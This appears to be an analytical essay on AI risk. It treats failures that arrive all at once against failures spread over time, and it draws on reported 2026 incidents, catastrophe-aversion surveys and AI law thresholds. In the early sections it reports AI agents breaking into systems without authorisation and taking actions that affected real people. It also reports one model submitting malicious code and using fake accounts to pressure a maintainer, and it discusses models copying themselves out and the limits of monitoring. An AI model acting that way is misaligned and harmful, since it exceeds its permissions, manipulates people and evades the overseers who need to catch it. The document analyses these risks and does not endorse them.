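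A single attempt is even harder to catch. If staff check a random 1% of a model's work, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred acts of sabotage, but only a 1% chance of catching the act if there is just one. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in 2025, when it said its evidence about Opus 4 gave strong reassurance about plans that required long, reliable work without detection, but "less reassurance" about harm from one-off actions.

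In the August report, Anthropic applies the argument from repeated attempts only to reversible threats. It argues separately about irreversible ones, which mainly involve a model copying itself to computers outside the company or running without permission inside the company. Anthropic expects to stop these too before they cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, or contain the harm if one did.

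In a hacking exercise set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, testers would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour at least once. Rarer behaviour takes more runs to detect. If the worst action in the exercise occurs in one run out of 43, they would need 128 runs for the same chance of seeing it.

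Anthropic's own incidents are evidence against the third step. The January 2026 break-in went undetected for about seven months, although the model made no special effort to hide it. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should be confident that the company would notice more dangerous behaviour, when it overlooked three other break-ins until OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. Mowshowitz also doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different from the kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If it looked the same, staff could see an attempt without realising what it meant.

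Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind the estimate but agreed that the risk is low. That agreement is modest support, because Jurkovic and colleagues based METR's review solely on the company's internal version of the report.

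### Could reckless agents cause a permanent loss?

Most of the known incidents of 2026 look more like recklessness than a bid for power. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four break-ins in which Claude kept trying to solve the exercise it had been given, except when it tried to end the task. Anthropic attributes the break-ins partly to Claude's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

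Reckless agents can still be devious. In the worst of the British runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

Agents whose only goal is to finish their tasks have no obvious reason to wait until people are weak, or to oppose people who are repairing the damage. The argument from repeated attempts therefore applies better to these agents, as long as somebody reads the records.

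Agents could still cause permanent loss on a huge scale with a single action. An agent that released a deadly engineered virus to complete an experiment would be just as dangerous as one that wanted to kill people. Few agents should ever be able to do this, but the number depends on what companies and governments let them control.

A careless AI could also train a new model that turns out to be misaligned, even if the first AI was not. Mowshowitz attributes this point to Nate Soares, a researcher who works with Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's main threat model is too narrow because it leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes. OpenAI's agents had unintentionally corrupted part of the company's training process.

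Mass failures of ordinary services are less likely to be permanent. If agents wiped the records of most of the world's power companies in one day, many people could die, but engineers could rebuild the systems without an intelligent opponent working against them. Rebuilding would be harder if companies no longer employed people who knew how to run a grid without AI.

Reckless agents seem much less likely to cause a permanent loss than agents that seek power, and some of the precautions against them are simpler. A company can require a person's approval before an agent deletes a backup, starts training a new model or operates dangerous laboratory equipment. It can also delay these actions, so that if a hundred agents make the same mistake in one afternoon, someone can review their requests before any are carried out. An agent that wanted power might try to deceive the reviewer, and Mythos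 5 has already tried something similar with its fake accounts.

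## How much of the extra badness does the lost chance to learn explain?

Suppose an AI model wipes a hundred companies' records in one afternoon. If the same flaw had struck once a week, it might have caused only 24 losses, because the developer would have had time to fix it. The lost chance to learn can explain most of why the hundred losses are worse than the 24. It does not explain why a hundred losses in one afternoon would be worse than a hundred over two years. Even for the same flaw, there is no single correct percentage for how much of the extra harm comes from lost learning, because lost learning and overstretched helpers make each other's effects worse.

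### When the flaw is the same

In the main example of the earlier formula, a flaw that would otherwise cause 100 failures causes only 24 if the failures are spread over 100 weeks and people fix the flaw along the way. If the failures all come within four weeks, all 100 happen. Suppose each failure does one unit of harm when failures come separately and 1.5 units (an invented figure) when they come together, because the specialists who restore lost records can't help everyone at once and companies stay closed for longer. The total harm is then 24 units in the slow case and 150 in the sudden one, a gap of 126.

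In the slow case there are 24 harms of one unit each. Without the chance to learn, the number rises to 100, which adds 76 units. If the helpers are then overstretched as well, each of the 100 harms is half a unit worse, which adds another 50. Lost learning therefore explains 76 of the 126 extra units, or about 60%.

The answer changes if we count the effect of overstretched helpers first. That effect adds 12 units, because only 24 harms occur when learning is still possible. Removing the chance to learn then adds 76 harms at 1.5 units each, or 114 units, so lost learning explains about 90% of the 126 extra units.

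The two answers differ by 38 units, which is an extra half unit for each of 76 harms. Those units arise only when both causes are present, because a chance to learn would have prevented the 76 harms, and enough helpers would have kept them no worse than usual. Splitting the units evenly between the two causes gives an answer of 75%, but that is only a convention, since no division is the correct one.

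People can often make practical decisions without working out how much of the extra badness each cause explains. Spreading the failures out restores the chance to learn and relieves the helpers, so it saves all 126 units. Hiring enough helpers for the worst afternoon saves 50.

The percentages also depend heavily on the inputs. If *n* harms happen in the slow case and *N* in the sudden one, and each costs *c* units in the sudden case, lost learning explains (*N* − *n*)/(*cN* − *n*) of the gap when counted first, and *c* times as much when counted last. With *N* = 100, this gives:

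| Fix quality | Harms in the slow case | Cost of each harm in the sudden case | Gap | Explained by lost learning, counted first | Counted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 145 | 66% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 24 | 1.5 | 126 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 24 | 3 | 276 | 28% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 81 | 1.5 | 69 | 28% | 41% |

With a fix quality of 0.2, lost learning explains less than half the gap in either order, because people would have learned little between failures anyway. A fix this poor is quite possible. For example, the modifications to the Comet did not address its cabin, nor did OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 address its agents' search for forbidden routes.

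The higher percentages may be too low, because they assume that 24 sudden harms would overstretch the helpers as badly as a hundred would. If 24 sudden harms caused only 1.1 units of badness each, then with the helpers already busy, losing the chance to learn would add about 124 of the 126 extra units, or 98%.

Overstretched staff can also lengthen the loop time, since the engineers who should be writing the fix may be busy restoring customers' data. The delay makes no difference to failures that have already happened, but it matters when failures are spread over a somewhat longer period. If a hundred failures would come over 10 weeks, 53 of them happen with a four-week loop. If overwork doubles the loop to eight weeks, 85 happen. The extra 32 harms are due to both overstretched staff and a late fix, so an analyst could reasonably put them under either heading.

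### When the number of harms is the same

Suppose a hundred companies will lose their records, whether on the same day or spread out over time. Losing them on the same day leaves a company worse off only if it has to wait longer for help or its customers and suppliers are in trouble too.

People can easily give the slow series too much credit for the losses that learning prevents. With a four-week loop and a fix quality of 0.8, a flaw that causes a hundred losses over 100 weeks would have caused about 430 if nobody had acted, so learning prevented about 330. Someone who prefers the slow series may be thinking of those 330 companies, but the flaw behind the sudden losses may never have threatened them.

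Learning can still prevent harms outside the hundred, because the developer may discover related flaws or build a safer successor. Suppose the lesson from the first deletion would prevent one harm from other flaws every ten weeks. If the sudden losses come at the start of the 100 weeks, the developer learns this lesson as early as it would in the slow case. If they come at the end, it learns almost 100 weeks later, and other flaws harm about ten more companies, a small number compared with the hundred.

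People could even learn more from sudden losses. The developer has a hundred cases to compare on the first day, and a disaster may prompt reforms that scattered losses would not. But when losses come slowly, engineers can try a fix, see where it fails and try again. So when the number of harms is the same, it isn't clear which timing leads to better lessons for other systems.

### Four test cases

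Real disasters mix these effects together, but invented cases can separate them.

If nobody can fix a flaw or switch off the system that has it, all hundred failures happen whether they come in an afternoon or over two years, so lost learning explains none of the extra badness. In the example above, the gap shrinks to the 50 units that come from overstretched helpers. Such flaws must be rare, because people can usually at least stop using a product. Flaws in models that anyone can download come closer to this than most, since the developer can't correct every copy.

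Suppose the flaw is fixable, but the developer will retire the model tomorrow and never build another. If a hundred companies lose their records today, lessons about the model are nearly worthless. But the companies lose just as much as they would have on the model's first day, and 76 of them could have escaped if the failures had been spread over the previous two years. Those 76 avoidable losses are the main harm from the lost chance to learn, and retiring the model doesn't reduce them. Anyone who thinks the disaster is about as bad on the model's last day as on its first is giving little weight to future lessons.

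Retirement also limits how much spreading failures out can help. If the model retires in four weeks and a fix takes four weeks, spreading the failures over that time doesn't help.

With unlimited helpers, every harm adds one unit of badness, however many come at once. The gap is then 76 units, and lost learning explains all of it. If the number of harms is also the same whether they arrive together or spread out, the gap disappears, unless the sudden losses do wider economic damage.

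Finally, suppose a developer notices every failure immediately and can fix anything in a minute, again with a fix quality of 0.8. A hundred failures spread evenly over a five-hour afternoon would then lead to about 21 harms, the same as over 100 weeks, because the developer would have time to make a fix before the next failure. But if every copy of the model misread the date exactly at midnight, even a one-minute fix would come too late to help any of the hundred companies.

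### Do people think deaths in one accident are worse?

Economists call a dislike of concentrated deaths "catastrophe aversion." *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines it by comparing two risks with the same expected number of deaths. The more catastrophic risk is a mean-preserving spread of the other, which means it puts more weight on the extremes. Someone who prefers the less catastrophic risk is catastrophe averse.

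The US President and Vice President, for example, travel separately. If they shared a plane, either both would survive or both would die. On separate planes, it is more likely that one of them dies and much less likely that both do, but the expected number of deaths is the same. In 1968, however, the economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective but not which one. He thought they should fly together, because each member's chance of survival is the same either way and they would almost eliminate the risk that some are left to mourn the others.

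This definition holds the expected number of deaths constant, so it excludes the main effect of lost learning. Surveys that use it are therefore relevant to comparing a hundred sudden harms with a hundred slow ones, although many of them cover uncertain death tolls and not timing.

Only three of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list point to catastrophe aversion. Thirteen point to a preference for the more catastrophic option, and three do not clearly point to either. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked the question closest to the one here in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*. They asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate ones were.

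Jones-Lee and Loomes also found reason to value safety on the Underground considerably more than safety on the roads. The difference seemed to be due entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and "nothing whatsoever" to the possibility of large accidents.

Hazard experts seem to have similar attitudes. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) gave experts and lay people choices involving 1 to 100 potential deaths, and neither group was averse to large accidents. In one experiment on road accidents, participants chose as if the badness of an accident grows with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. By that estimate, an accident that kills six people is about as bad as four or five accidents that kill one each.

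Some studies did find catastrophe aversion. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*, asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1% risk of death for each. The expected toll is one death either way, but the separate risks carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118 people, 100 preferred the certain death. In a later replication by other researchers, 42 of 53 preferred the separate risks. Another study found strong aversion among 22 senior French administrators, who may have been thinking of their own responsibility for local safety. A third found it for nuclear accidents, which people find especially frightening.

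The answers also depend on wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save exactly 200 people, while the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when it described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Basing a numerical penalty for catastrophes on one survey would be unwise if changing a few words can reverse the majority.

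Administrators may also disagree with the public they serve. In a 2012 Swedish study of traffic safety, the public preferred preventing frequent accidents that each kill one person. About 40% of administrators agreed, about 40% preferred preventing large accidents, and the rest had no preference.

Participants in Rheinberger's study said that the authorities should be held accountable for repeated small accidents, but tended to see rare large ones as chance events. This suggests that people who think separate accidents are worse may be judging whether someone failed to learn. If 25 people die in 25 separate accidents, the operator has had 24 opportunities to look for a common cause, whereas a single accident that kills all 25 offers none until they are dead. The surveys did not test this explanation, and people could also have assumed that separate accidents would continue.

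If this is right, people can consistently believe that sudden harm is dangerous because nobody can intervene, and that a long series of similar harms is shameful because somebody could have intervened. The first belief is about how many people will suffer, and the second is about who is to blame.

### Accidents as signals

These results may seem to conflict with how people react to real disasters. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator wrote that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare severe ones. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving was more dangerous.

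In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued that no function of the number of deaths adequately models the social cost of an accident, partly because accidents are also signals of what may happen in future. Researchers had often proposed that the social cost of *N* deaths in one accident grows as *N*^α, with α above 1 if one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. When Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether to reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300, more than 70% chose to reduce the small ones.

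How much people learn from an accident depends on what they already know. They learn very little about driving from a fatal car crash on an icy road. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems for the first time, people may learn that thousands of copies could do the same, even if nobody suffers serious harm. It is then reasonable to be more alarmed by the break-in than by the crash, because the expected number of future harms has risen by more.

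This partly defends what Zeckhauser (1996), in *Economics of Catastrophes*, calls the "catastrophe mentality", the habit of giving concentrated losses more weight than scattered ones. Zeckhauser's example is a 1994 airliner crash near Pittsburgh that people regarded as a catastrophe, although about 1,000 people died on American roads that week without similar attention. This difference is hard to justify if only the deaths matter. But the crash eventually led investigators to a rudder flaw that other Boeing 737s shared, whereas the road deaths probably had hundreds of unrelated causes, most of them familiar. The airliner crash therefore deserved unusually close investigation, even if its victims' deaths were no worse than anyone else's.

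The survey evidence is limited because the questions were necessarily hypothetical and most concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected toll is the same, but Sunstein argues that losing two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. One can agree without thinking that one large train crash is worse than several smaller ones that kill the same number in total, since a country that loses most of its people may be unable to look after the survivors or recover. A permanent loss of the ability to respond would matter even more.

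### Should policy give catastrophes extra weight?

Standard cost-benefit analysis gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. Analysts multiply the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per death, so a 50% chance that two people die counts the same as the certainty that one does. According to Rheinberger and Treich, regulators in various European countries also limit how often accidents of each size may happen. The limit on accidents that kill at least *d* people is commonly proportional to 1/*d*^γ. The limit for accidents that kill at least 100 people is then a tenth of the limit for those that kill at least 10 if γ = 1, and a hundredth if γ = 2. Values above 1 imply catastrophe aversion, but Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical foundation.

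It is also difficult to avoid catastrophes without giving up other aims. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. Catastrophe aversion favours replacing this with a toss that decides which one dies. The expected number of deaths is still one, and each person's chance of survival is still a half, but now one person will always live and the other will die. Someone who cares about equal outcomes might prefer the original toss. The most common ways of adding up people's welfare treat the two tosses as equally good.

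American AI laws use a cruder distinction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the definitions in Illinois and New York as virtually identical. Those states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

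Suppose a flaw leads unsupervised agents to steal $20 million from each of a hundred companies. If they do so in one afternoon and the authorities treat the thefts as one incident, the $2 billion total is well above the threshold. If the thefts happen over two years, they might never qualify, because each is only 2% of the threshold and the Act's definitions don't explain when several failures with the same cause count as one incident.

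The lost chance to learn partly justifies this distinction. After the first few thefts, victims can sue, police can investigate and the developer can repair the model, so special rules are less necessary than when all the thefts happen at once. But this assumes that people notice the early thefts. If they don't, as happened for years with the Post Office's Horizon system, slow harm can be just as hard to stop, and the threshold excludes it for no good reason. Lawmakers could address this by adding up the harms from a shared flaw over a year or two.

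The threshold matters because the Act requires large developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require those plans to cover smaller harms. It may become more important, because a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals for Congress used the same figures as a minimum for blocking a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (October 2026).

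A high threshold for catastrophe need not prevent learning from smaller failures, since California also requires developers to report a loss of control that injures one person. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Act as a way to generate evidence for future policy. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. It may also pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The Act does not list other developers as recipients, although their systems may have the same flaw and they could act on the details soonest.

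### Counting lost learning twice

Anyone who adds a penalty for catastrophes has to check that the estimate doesn't already include the loss the penalty represents. In the illustrative account, the sudden case has 100 harms and the slow case has 24, because people had no time to learn in the sudden case. Suppose an analyst multiplies the sudden total of 150 units by another 1.5 for lost learning. The total rises to 225, and the gap between the two cases rises from 126 to 201. The additional 75 units are an error, because the 76 extra harms in the sudden case already account for the lost learning.

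An analyst who ignores learning can make the opposite mistake by counting a hundred harms in the slow series too, and may then use a penalty for large disasters in place of the missing calculation. Leaving aside the effect of overstretched helpers, the correct ratio of the sudden case to the slow one is 100 to 24. If the analyst scores the sudden case as *N*^α and the slow one as a hundred separate harms, an α of about 1.31 gives this ratio. With a fix quality of 0.2, the correct ratio is 100 to 81 and the right α is only about 1.05. The number of sudden harms is a hundred for both flaws, so no single exponent works for both. It is better to estimate how many harms a fix would prevent and leave α at 1, unless there is another reason to give large disasters more weight.

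Counting public alarm as a harm can lead to the same error. Fear is itself a harm, and it may also lead people to waste money or take greater risks, such as driving instead of flying. But if people would pay a lot to avoid another disaster because they expect it to lead to more failures, the amount they would pay already reflects those failures, and an analyst who adds a separate forecast of them counts them twice.
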